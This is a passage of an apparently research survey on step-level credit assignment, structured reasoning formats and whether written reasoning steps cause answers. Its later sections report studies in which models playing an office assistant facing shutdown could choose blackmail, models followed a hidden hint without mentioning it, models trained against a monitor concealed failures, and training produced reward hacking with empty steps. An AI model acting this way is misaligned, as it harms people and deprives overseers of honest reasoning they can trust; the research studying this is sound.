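| Just before the wrong step | 0.07% | 31 |
| The replacement, written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| The replacement, written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Going back to just before the mistake barely helped on these problems, and the model usually needed to be given a better step. SRPO restarts from the step the model identifies as its first mistake and relies on the model to find a better one by itself, which may work on problems the model sometimes solves. Without the reference solution, the replacement steps were about a ninth as effective.

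Fine-tuning on the correct continuation as well as the replacement made the results worse. The model solved 111 of 235 test problems at least once, compared with 202 when training stopped at the replacement. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying the complete solution makes the model explore less during reinforcement learning.

They trained on 1,076 problems for which the method had found a useful replacement. The table gives accuracy on four sets of competition problems. For AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct:

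| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 |
| Rewritten full solutions, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

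On IMO-AnswerBench, accuracy rose by 13.9 points, from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone accounted for 11.8 of those points, and InT added 2.2. The test used only 40 of the benchmark's problems, which were chosen by hand because their answers were easy to check, and the training data came partly from the rest. Across all four benchmarks, InT outperformed reinforcement learning alone by an average of 3.0 points.

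InT had a larger lead over the other ways of using reference solutions. Training on the reference solutions themselves made the model worse on every benchmark, even after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how unfamiliar the text was to the model. InT's replacements were typically under 200 tokens, while an average rollout was nearly 7,000, so most of the training text was the model's own.

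*EDIT* (2026) includes an outside test of InT, in which models graded biology answers by fixed rules. The fine-tuning stage of InT reduced the grading error from 0.412 to 0.312, while GRPO reduced it only to 0.402. Adding reinforcement learning after InT raised the error slightly, to 0.325.

InT avoids one of DeepSeek's objections because no learned reward model scores the policy during reinforcement learning, so there are no step scores to exploit. InT still depends on the model to judge where its own reasoning went wrong, and a reference solution can make a valid alternative look like a mistake. *MInTRL* (2026) tries to reduce that risk. Its judge uses a private outline of a solution to look for the first error that the model cannot repair later, and is told not to count a different valid route as an error.

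## Do models that reason in discrete steps outperform free-form chain-of-thought?

Some papers compare a free-form model that gets uniform credit with a stepwise model that gets extra feedback on its steps, which mixes the effect of the format with the effect of credit assignment. Training a stepwise model with uniform credit helps separate them. Comparing it with the free-form model isolates the effect of the format, and comparing it with a stepwise model that gets credit for each step isolates the effect of credit assignment. The training data for free-form and stepwise models often differ too, because a model usually needs examples of a new format, and a stronger model usually writes them.

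### Asking and answering questions

One of the cleanest comparisons of formats comes from a small Stanford course project, *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models* (Jamwal and Bhat, 2026). Jamwal and Bhat trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to reason in question-and-answer pairs. The model writes a specific question inside "ask" tags, then answers it inside "reflect" tags. The last pair should check the solution.

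The main task was Countdown, in which the model is given some numbers and must write an equation that uses each one once to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one answer is 25 + 3 × 7. Checking an equation is easy, but finding one can take many attempts.

Training began with fine-tuning on example solutions. For the structured version, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote existing reasoning traces as pairs, under instructions to keep every computation and the final answer. Reinforcement learning with RLOO followed. Like GRPO, RLOO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. RLOO calculates it as the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts of the same problem.

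The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Training | Free-form | Ask and reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.75 | 30.40 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.63 | 59.90 |
| The same, with a judge scoring the pairs | – | 62.30 |

After fine-tuning, the two formats were 1.65 points apart. Reinforcement learning then added 19.9 points to the free-form model and 29.5 to the structured one. Credit was uniform in both runs, so the final gap of 11.3 points comes from the format or from another difference that accompanied it.

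The rewritten examples are one possible explanation. Gemini was instructed to end every trace with a check of the solution, which is especially useful in Countdown because a model can test whether an equation reaches the target and try another if it doesn't. A fairer test of the pairs would also give the free-form model examples rewritten by Gemini, with the same final check but no tags.

The experiment also used only 50 test problems, so the gap amounts to between five and six problems, and Jamwal and Bhat trained each version just once. The task involves only arithmetic, and a model this small may need more help organising its work than a larger one.

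### A judge for every pair, but one reward

The judge in the last row of the table is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It gives each pair two scores of −1, 0 or +1, one for the relevance of the question and one for the quality of the answer. It might score the failed pens rollout like this:

| Question | Answer | Relevance | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many pens are there? | 12 × 8 = 96 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
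| How many are good? | 96 − 15 = 71 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| How many bags do they fill? | 71 ÷ 9 = 7 remainder 8 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

These scores identify the subtraction as wrong, but the training program doesn't use them to credit each step separately. It averages them into one number, 0.67, and multiplies that by a weight of 0.35 to get 0.23. A valid format adds 0.1, so the rollout's total reward is 0.33. If the other rollouts average 0.8, every token in this one gets an advantage of −0.47, including those in the correct multiplication.

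The judge's contribution therefore doesn't come from step-level credit, and it is hard to distinguish from chance. With the judge weighted at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, the model scored 61.80%, 60.10% and 62.30%, compared with 59.90% without the judge. The largest gain is about one problem.

Jamwal and Bhat kept the weight λ below 0.4 so that a well-presented wrong answer could never earn more than a badly presented correct one. The lowest reward for a correct answer in a valid format is 0.9 − λ and the highest for a wrong answer is 0.1 + λ, so the two are equal at λ = 0.4. They saw no reward hacking in these runs, although a higher weight in an earlier run had encouraged wordy pairs with little content.

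On the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, the structured model scored 35.5% after fine-tuning, 41.5% after reinforcement learning and 42.6% with the judge. Jamwal and Bhat didn't train a free-form model on this task, so the results show the effect of reinforcement learning but not of the format. The untrained model's free-form score can't serve as the comparison, because it ranged from about 12% to 19% depending on how a program extracted the answer.

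How a model presents its answer can change its score. *R³L* (2026) compares two formats without additional training. One puts the reasoning and the answer in tags, while the other puts the final answer in a mathematical box. On GSM8K, two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with tags than with boxes, which *R³L* attributes to their extensive training with boxes. Llama-3.2-3B scored about the same in both formats. Comparing free-form with stepwise reasoning can therefore mislead if the two versions also mark their answers differently.

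### Separating scratch work from conclusions

In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested a stepwise format on larger models and far more data. They cut a million free-form solutions to mathematics problems into pieces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". They put each piece inside "try" tags and had Llama-70B-Instruct add the piece's main conclusion inside "outcome" tags. In the failed pens rollout, a try block might contain the whole subtraction attempt, and the outcome block would contain the conclusion that 71 good pens remain.

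They fine-tuned each model once on the original solutions and once on the structured ones. There was no reinforcement learning, so credit assignment played no part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Llama-Nemotron-8B, free-form | Llama-Nemotron-8B, structured | Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | Qwen2.5-7B, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
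| Minerva Math | 48.2 | 53.3 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 90.4 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.9 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| AMC23 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| TheoremQA | 55.0 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Average | 71.0 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 68.7 |

Sarwar and colleagues report average gains of 3.66% for Llama-Nemotron and 8.08% for Qwen relative to their free-form scores, which equal 2.6 and 5.1 percentage points. About 90% of Qwen's total gain comes from AMC23 and AIME 2024, where the structured model answered 11 more of the 70 questions correctly. On the other five benchmarks, it gained an average of only 0.7 points. Llama-Nemotron's gain was spread more evenly.

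The outcome blocks also make solutions about 15% longer, which gives the structured models more tokens to compute with. To control for this, Sarwar and colleagues trained another version of Llama-Nemotron with every conclusion replaced by a meaningless symbol repeated to the same length. This version averaged 72.2%, keeping nearly half the improvement.

The remaining 1.4 points are weak evidence that the conclusions themselves help. Nearly all of that difference comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024 and one more on AMC23. Across the other five benchmarks, the two versions differ by an average of 0.1 points. The control also kept the try blocks, so it doesn't test whether dividing the solution helps.

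A clearer benefit of discrete steps is that the model can discard its scratch work. Sarwar and colleagues trained Llama-Nemotron further to continue from the conclusions alone, then deleted each try block once its outcome was complete. This cut the context by about 85%, but average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, below the free-form model's 71.0%. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, from 63.3% to 46.7%. If a boundary falls in the middle of a calculation, or the summary leaves out something important, the model can't recover the missing information.

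### Generate, verify, revise

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found that existing reasoning models spend much of their effort checking and revising, yet more than 90% of revisions left a correct answer correct or a wrong one wrong. Their method, Structured Reasoning (SCR), divides reasoning into three parts by purpose. The model writes an answer, judges whether it is correct, and revises it only if it judges the answer wrong.

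SCR starts with fine-tuning on examples of this pattern. When the first answer in an example is wrong, the program leaves its tokens out of the update, so the model learns to criticise the mistake but not to make it. Two stages of GRPO follow. The first covers only the first answer and the verdict:

| First answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.1 |
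| Wrong | Wrong | 1.1 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.1 |

The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 1 for an accurate verdict and 0.1 for following the format. The answer and the verdict share a single advantage, so a wrong answer with an accurate verdict gets the same credit as a correct answer with an inaccurate one, even though the two need opposite corrections. Only the revision's credit is separate, because this stage leaves the revision out.

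The second stage trains on the whole response and adds a penalty for revising. Apart from the format reward, the model gets 0.9 if it corrects a wrong answer, −0.3 if it tries and fails, and 0 if it leaves the answer alone. The expected reward for revising a wrong answer is 0.9*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success, and this is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. An unnecessary revision subtracts 0.5 from the reward, which encourages the model to stop once it has the right answer.

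The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.6 | 24.7 |
| GRPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on free-form traces, then GRPO | 39.0 | 46.7 | 33.4 |
| SCR, fine-tuning only | 26.5 | 39.2 | 29.2 |
| SCR, after the first stage of GRPO | 34.7 | 43.9 | 33.5 |
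| SCR, complete | 39.8 | 48.0 | 34.3 |

SCR beat free-form fine-tuning followed by GRPO by 0.8 points on two models and 1.3 on the third. SCR also used new rewards and different training examples, so these small leads can't be credited to the format alone. Fine-tuning on SCR's format made both Qwen models worse than they were before training, so the benefit depended on the reinforcement learning that followed.

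SCR had a larger effect on response length. Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 problems were almost 50% shorter with SCR than with common alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B also became better at judging its own answers to mathematics problems, with its average accuracy rising from 56% before training to 87% after the first stage of GRPO.

Han and colleagues also trained the structured models with a reward for the final answer alone. The staged rewards worked better on all three. Both versions wrote in the same format, so this comparison is better evidence that the extra feedback helps than the comparison with free-form models. However, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging each part and how much came from training in stages.

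Structured prompts can also shorten reasoning without training. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) finds that, for writing code, structured prompts use about 10% of the tokens of reasoning-style chain-of-thought but reach only 85% to 95% of its accuracy.

### Formats that make reasoning worse

Before most of these training methods appeared, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) concluded that strict formats can hinder tasks that need a lot of reasoning but help with classification, where a fixed list of permitted answers prevents some mistakes. Most of the loss in performance disappeared when the model first answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer to the required format.

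In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The models wrote either freely or in one of four formats, including JSON. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average when they used the formats, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

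In the downloadable models, just asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Blocking every token that would break the format, a common way to enforce it, lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points.

Length may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the free-form responses to the same questions. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the response became much shorter or much longer. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two.

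A format can also help by making a model do work it would otherwise skip. On the logic puzzles, the four formats raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 7 to 14 points when the program didn't enforce them. The model's free-form mistakes were mostly real reasoning errors, and the template seemed to make it apply the puzzle's constraints more reliably. OLMo 3.1 32B sometimes guessed without reasoning when it wrote freely, and a required reasoning field prevented this.

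These formats mostly put one block of reasoning in one field and the answer in another, so they test how much formatting hurts performance more than how much discrete steps help. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a more demanding JSON format in which the model had to state its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach, a series of steps with checks, and the answer. Fan also had the model give the same content in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of JSON from that of the longer instructions.

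The table gives accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet lost almost no accuracy. The other two models lost 8 to 9 points when they had to cover the required items in prose, and a further 28 and 19 points when they had to use JSON. On GSM8K, where the problems are easier, JSON changed every model's accuracy by 4 points or less.

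Much of Haiku's loss came from the many JSON responses that reached the token limit before they were complete. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points with four times as many tokens and no unfinished responses. When the models reasoned freely before writing the JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%.

With JSON, Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but gained about 1 point on MATH-500 in Lee and colleagues' test. Fan's test had harder problems and a JSON format with more fields. The size of the loss therefore depends on the format, and a result for one format doesn't generalize to all structured reasoning.

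Fan attributes the pattern to spare capacity. A model that can easily solve a problem can also handle the format, while one near its limit loses some of its reasoning ability. This fits the difference between easy and hard problems, but accuracy without JSON did not predict whether Sonnet or Haiku had capacity to spare. The two were almost equally accurate without JSON and lost very different amounts of accuracy with it.

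Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is consistent with the small changes on GSM8K. But even a strong model can lose some accuracy when the problems are hard enough. On AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of 7 correct answers out of 133.

### Do the effects disappear in stronger models?

A format often harms stronger models less, but it also helps them less. In Thought-ICS, numbered steps helped Llama 3B and Qwen 7B far more than Llama 70B, and RA3's comments in code helped two smaller models more than an 8-billion-parameter one. This may be because stronger models can structure their reasoning without being given a format.

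Training can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Code-CoT lowered a model's accuracy until fine-tuning taught the model the format. A prompt-only test therefore doesn't show how well a model would reason in a format after learning it. In SCR, however, fine-tuning didn't bring the Qwen models above their original accuracy, but reinforcement learning did.

The studies that trained models in both formats used models far smaller than the best current systems. Jamwal and Bhat trained at half a billion parameters, Han and colleagues at 3 to 8 billion, and Sarwar and colleagues at 7 and 8 billion. None of these studies shows whether a frontier model would benefit from being required to reason in discrete steps during training.

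Most public information about reasoning models describes free-form thinking followed by a more organised answer. According to Sarwar and colleagues, most reasoning models do the bulk of their work in a single block. They often divide the problem into smaller ones inside that block, but without marking which parts are scratch work and which are conclusions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero followed this pattern, since its reward required tags around the reasoning as a whole but no structure within it.

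This arrangement may explain why format requirements often do less harm when a model can think first. When Lee and colleagues turned on thinking in the downloadable models, fewer than 3% of the sentences in the thinking section mentioned anything related to the format. The models worked on the problem first and the format later. Format requirements did little harm to some closed models even without thinking, but Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to special training, broader training or scale.

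Frontier developers may keep free-form thinking because it works well with outcome rewards, needs no specially formatted examples and leaves the model free to choose its own steps, so their use of it doesn't prove that discrete steps are worse. But a stepwise method has to outperform a model that can already divide up a problem, rather than one that writes an undivided stream of text.

### Sorting the comparisons

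The comparisons below fall into three groups by what changed between the two versions. Under "format only", neither version received step-level credit. Under "credit only", both versions used the same format, or the method scored text without requiring a new format. Under "both", the format changed along with either the feedback or how the program assigned credit.

| What changed | Comparison | Result | Main caution |
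|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | Jamwal and Bhat: free-form and ask/reflect, after reinforcement learning | 48.6% → 59.9% | 50 problems, one run, rewritten examples |
| Format only | Sarwar and colleagues: free-form and try/outcome | 71.0% → 73.6%; 63.6% → 68.7% | Extra tokens and summaries from a larger model |
| Format only | Fan: detailed prose and JSON, Haiku 4.5 | 80.7% → 52.5% | Many responses reached the token limit |
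| Format only | He and Li: ordinary prompt and numbered headings | 43.4% → 43.8% | Prompting only, one small model |
| Format only | Code-CoT: ordinary format and fine-tuned Code-CoT | 67.95% → 69.55% | Stronger models wrote the examples |
| Format only | Samanta and colleagues: quoted errors and numbered steps | Restart before the first error: 47.5% → 65.5% | Same initial text, so no test of first answers |
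| Credit only | CE-GRPO: uniform credit and shared-prefix resampling | 72.61% → 76.04% | Different numbers of rollouts per prompt |
| Credit only | VinePPO: value network and sampling from step boundaries | More accurate on MATH and GSM8K | Extra sampling for every update |
| Credit only | R²OPL: without and with step-level adjustment | 58.8% → 59.4% | Weak signal for each step's effect |
| Credit only | SRPO, in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*: GRPO and restarts at the suspected mistake | Best method on 7 and 6 of 10 benchmarks | Large variation between some runs |
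| Both | Han and colleagues: free-form fine-tuning with GRPO, and SCR | Gains of 0.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points | Different training examples |
| Both | PRoSFI: free-form with outcome reward, and formally checked steps | Accuracy 91.3% → 93.0%; soundness 22.0% → 76.1% | One reward per response |
| Both | Deng and colleagues: outcome reward and matching expert steps | 24.5% → 26.9% | Adds expert solutions |

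## Does credit for a written step identify what caused the answer?

A training method can raise accuracy even if it often misjudges individual steps, because the errors can cancel out over many rollouts. But people who use credit to explain why a model gave an answer, or who read the steps to check what a model is doing, need to know whether a step caused the outcome and whether its words describe the computation behind it.

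### Compared with what?

To call a step the cause of a failure is to claim that something else in its place would have turned out better. Zhang turns this into a procedure. Restore the state just before the step, let one branch take the step and another take an alternative, and finish both under the same rules. The step's credit is the average difference in reward:

credit = E[reward with the step − reward with the alternative]

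If both branches start from the same state and use the same policy and answer check, the average over many pairs is an unbiased estimate of this difference. The difference still depends on which alternative is used. In the pens problem, the chances of success given earlier were 0.6 before the subtraction, 0.7 after the correct result of 81, and 0.1 after 71.

| Alternative to "96 − 15 = 71" | Chance of success with the alternative | Credit for the step |
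|---|---|---|
| A new step sampled from the model | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| The correct subtraction | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Another wrong result that is as hard to recover from | 0.1 | 0 |

All three numbers are right, but they measure different things. VinePPO estimates the first. The credit also depends on how the rollout is finished. If a stronger model took over after the subtraction and always caught the error and solved the problem, the credit would be 0 in every row.

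Researchers often have only logs of finished rollouts and can't restart them. Zhang notes that a causal estimate then needs two more conditions. Once the state is known, the choice of step must be unrelated to how each option would have turned out, and the policy must sometimes choose each option in that state.

### Two worlds with the same log

Without those conditions, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example built on a hidden coin flip. As a concrete version, suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B after reading a note that the log leaves out. The note is red half the time and blue otherwise. The agent picks A when the note is red and B when it is blue, and it always succeeds.

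| Note (not logged) | Tool chosen | Reward received | Reward for the other tool, world 1 | Reward for the other tool, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, tool A would always succeed and tool B would succeed half the time, so choosing A over B is worth +0.5. In world 2, the success rates are swapped, so the same choice is worth −0.5. Both worlds produce the same logged text, actions and rewards. A larger log would not help, because the worlds differ only in rewards that nobody observed.

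This problem is more serious for agents than for a model doing math. The math model samples its next step from the text so far, so two rollouts with the same prefix differ only by chance. An agent's results can also depend on web pages, files or other agents that the text does not fully describe, and restoring the text does not return them to their earlier state.

Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers: reruns from a restored state, logs that meet the two conditions, a model's simulation of what would have happened, and predictions or other proxies. Scores from process reward models and language-model judges remain proxies until someone checks them against reruns. When He and Li checked their proxy training signal against reruns, it matched the measured advantages only weakly. Their small gain suggests that a proxy can still be useful for training, but it is weak evidence about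 any particular step's effect.

### Does feeding the text back in restore the state?

Shared-prefix resampling assumes that a model given the same text returns to the same state. Matteson (2026) tested this assumption in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. If a program clears the cache and feeds the text back in, the model recomputes those results, but the hardware may add the numbers in a different order and round them differently. The order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing and on whether the model reads the text in one pass or generates it token by token. The resulting changes in token probabilities are tiny, but they can occasionally change which token is chosen, and therefore the text that follows.

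Matteson looked at tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, and compared the success rate after the chosen token with the rate after its closest rival. The experiment made each comparison three times with the same random seeds:

1. The model continued from the original cache.
2. The model did exactly the same again.
3. The program cleared the cache and fed the text back in.

The second pass measures the noise floor, which is how much supposedly identical runs disagree. The main test used school math problems with four continuations per option. When the run was repeated, the estimated credit changed sign, or moved to or from zero, at 15.1% of tokens. With re-fed text, it did so at 33.8%. Most of these changes involved zero, and only 3.9% of estimates switched between positive and negative. When Matteson used software that fixes the order of the additions, all three passes gave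 identical results.

Re-feeding shifted credit by an average of −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so training methods that average over many rollouts should be largely unaffected. It is also debatable whether the original cache gives the right value for training, since the model will process similar prefixes under many different rounding conditions.

The noise affects claims about particular tokens. When Matteson selected the tokens with the largest effects, the overlap between the original and re-fed selections was 0.68, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between two runs from the cache was 0.84. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which the shared seeds hide. With four continuations per option, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.35.

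Zhang recommends that researchers repeat identical branches, state whether they restored the text, the model's internal state or the whole environment, and report which random seeds they reused. Matteson's measurements cover one type of math problem and one inference program, so other systems may have a different floor.

### How do papers report their comparisons?

Zhang also audited the reporting in 42 papers on credit assignment:

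| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for whole rollouts | 40 |
| A test of the credit-assignment component itself | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the methods compared | 19 |
| The extra cost of credit assignment, as a direct measurement | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. Of the 15 papers on reasoning, only one repeated its training runs. This is a serious gap because many step-level methods lead by a few points, and scores can vary by more than that between runs, as they did in Meta's experiments with restarts.

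The 42 papers are not a random sample, and poor reporting does not mean a method fails. Zhang declines to rank the methods because their models, data and budgets differ too much. For the same reason, it is unwise to compare gains reported in separate papers.

### Can meaningless steps help?

Even a perfect estimate of a step's effect would not show whether the step's words describe what the model computed. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the connection between the two with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 examples, each containing a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and a path to the goal. For a second set of models, they swapped the records between mazes, so that each record had the right form but described a different maze.

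The table shows results on new mazes of the type used in training, before and after GRPO. A trace counts as valid only if every operation is legal and the search leads to the path the model gives.

| Mazes | Training traces | Accuracy before | Correct answers with valid traces, before | Accuracy after | Correct answers with valid traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
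| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes without traces reached only 10.0% accuracy. Swapped traces therefore helped a lot, even though a reader would learn nothing about the maze from them. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped traces and recovered when all the traces were swapped.

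GRPO had little effect on trace validity in mazes without loops. In mazes with loops, it raised accuracy by 33 points, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell by almost half. This can happen because GRPO rewards a correct path even when the trace before it is invalid.

Longer problems can also weaken the connection between the written steps and the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, on synthetic school math, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% for problems with 15 operations to 31.6% for problems with 23.

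These experiments show that reasoning text can help without making sense to a reader, but not that models generally ignore what they write. Most of the models were small and were trained only on mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A single illegal operation also makes a trace count as invalid, even if the trace is long and otherwise correct. In ordinary reasoning, the content often does matter. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) examines failed math solutions and finds that early errors typically carry through to the end, as 71 does in the pens problem.

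A credit-assignment method that checked whether each step was valid would reject every trace from the swapped models, including those that led to correct paths. Resampling would still measure whether a piece of text changed the chance of success, because it uses only what comes after that text.

### Reasoning text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe how text can be useful without being an explanation. They compare a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The person would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps leaving out most of their calculations or using a private code, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

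Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from all the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that writes out the sequence needs every number to calculate the next, but the list is an incomplete account of the calculation because it contains none of the multiplications. The written numbers also may not have their usual meaning. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it back. This program would work equally well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

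Levy and colleagues argue that only the text carries information from one token to the next, since a model could rebuild its cache from the text. Matteson's results qualify this slightly, because rounding makes the rebuilt cache differ from the original. These differences can change a continuation, but there is no sign that they store useful information.

The examples show that the text can fail to match the computation, but they don't show that this is common. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense.

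Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and call on researchers to stop treating these tokens as a record of thinking. They cite their own user studies, in which seeing a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong answers. But they exempt research on how the tokens help the model itself, which includes most credit-assignment methods that resample.

### Measuring a step's effect whatever it says

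Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Thought Branches* that text can influence an answer even if it does not explain the model's internal workings, and that resampling can measure this influence. In one experiment, they gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected 40 solutions in which the model followed the hint but never mentioned it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each solution and had the model finish it 100 times.

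As they kept more of the solution, the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The sentences therefore carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Someone reading the solution would miss the cause, but a method that measured each sentence's effect would detect a series of small shifts toward the wrong answer.

A sentence can also look decisive but have almost no effect on the answer. When Qwen3-8B judged job applications, a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but writing it barely changed the outcome because the earlier text had already determined it.

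In another experiment, four models played an office assistant that was about to be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Sentences that formed a plan affected whether the models chose blackmail more than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had very little effect.

Macar and colleagues measured this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the whole solution, because the model can write a lost idea again later. Interventional step credit tries to avoid the same problem by unlearning the step. A method that restarts only once, such as VinePPO, measures the effect of writing a step at that point, which can be much smaller than the effect of the idea. The effect of writing the step is usually the right quantity for training, because the model will have the same later opportunities to write the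 idea next time.

The source of the alternative sentence also mattered. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail mostly had little effect, while model-generated sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects. This supports Zhang's point that credit is always relative to a chosen alternative.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Resampling can establish that a step changed the outcome, and the maze experiments show why this evidence does not validate a reader's interpretation of the step's wording.

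### Can people rely on the steps for oversight?

Discrete steps make reasoning easier to inspect. A reviewer can refer to a step by number, check which earlier results it uses, or send it to a prover. But a step can pass these checks without having influenced the answer.

Outcome rewards do not reliably make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 types of puzzle. They cut the model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed its confidence in its final answer. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. On those 18 tasks, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it started to reason, so there was little credit to divide among the steps.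 Adding rewards for reasoning that affected the answer and that another model could follow improved both properties without lowering accuracy.

Step rewards can also improve the written steps. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether each step is supported by a document given to the model. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the final answer alone improved its answers but lowered the share of supported steps from about 68% to 64%. Adding a reward for supported steps improved both. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a mixture of 90% process reward and 10% outcome reward produced the highest share of logically valid solutions, at 60%. Neither result shows that the steps caused the answers, since a model could add well-supported steps to an answer it had already chosen.

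Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it less informative. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that models earned step rewards with correct statements that added nothing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues find that training against a monitor can lead a model to conceal its failures, though further training can restore much of the lost information. Supervised Reinforcement Learning leaves private thinking unscored, but this removes only the direct pressure on it.
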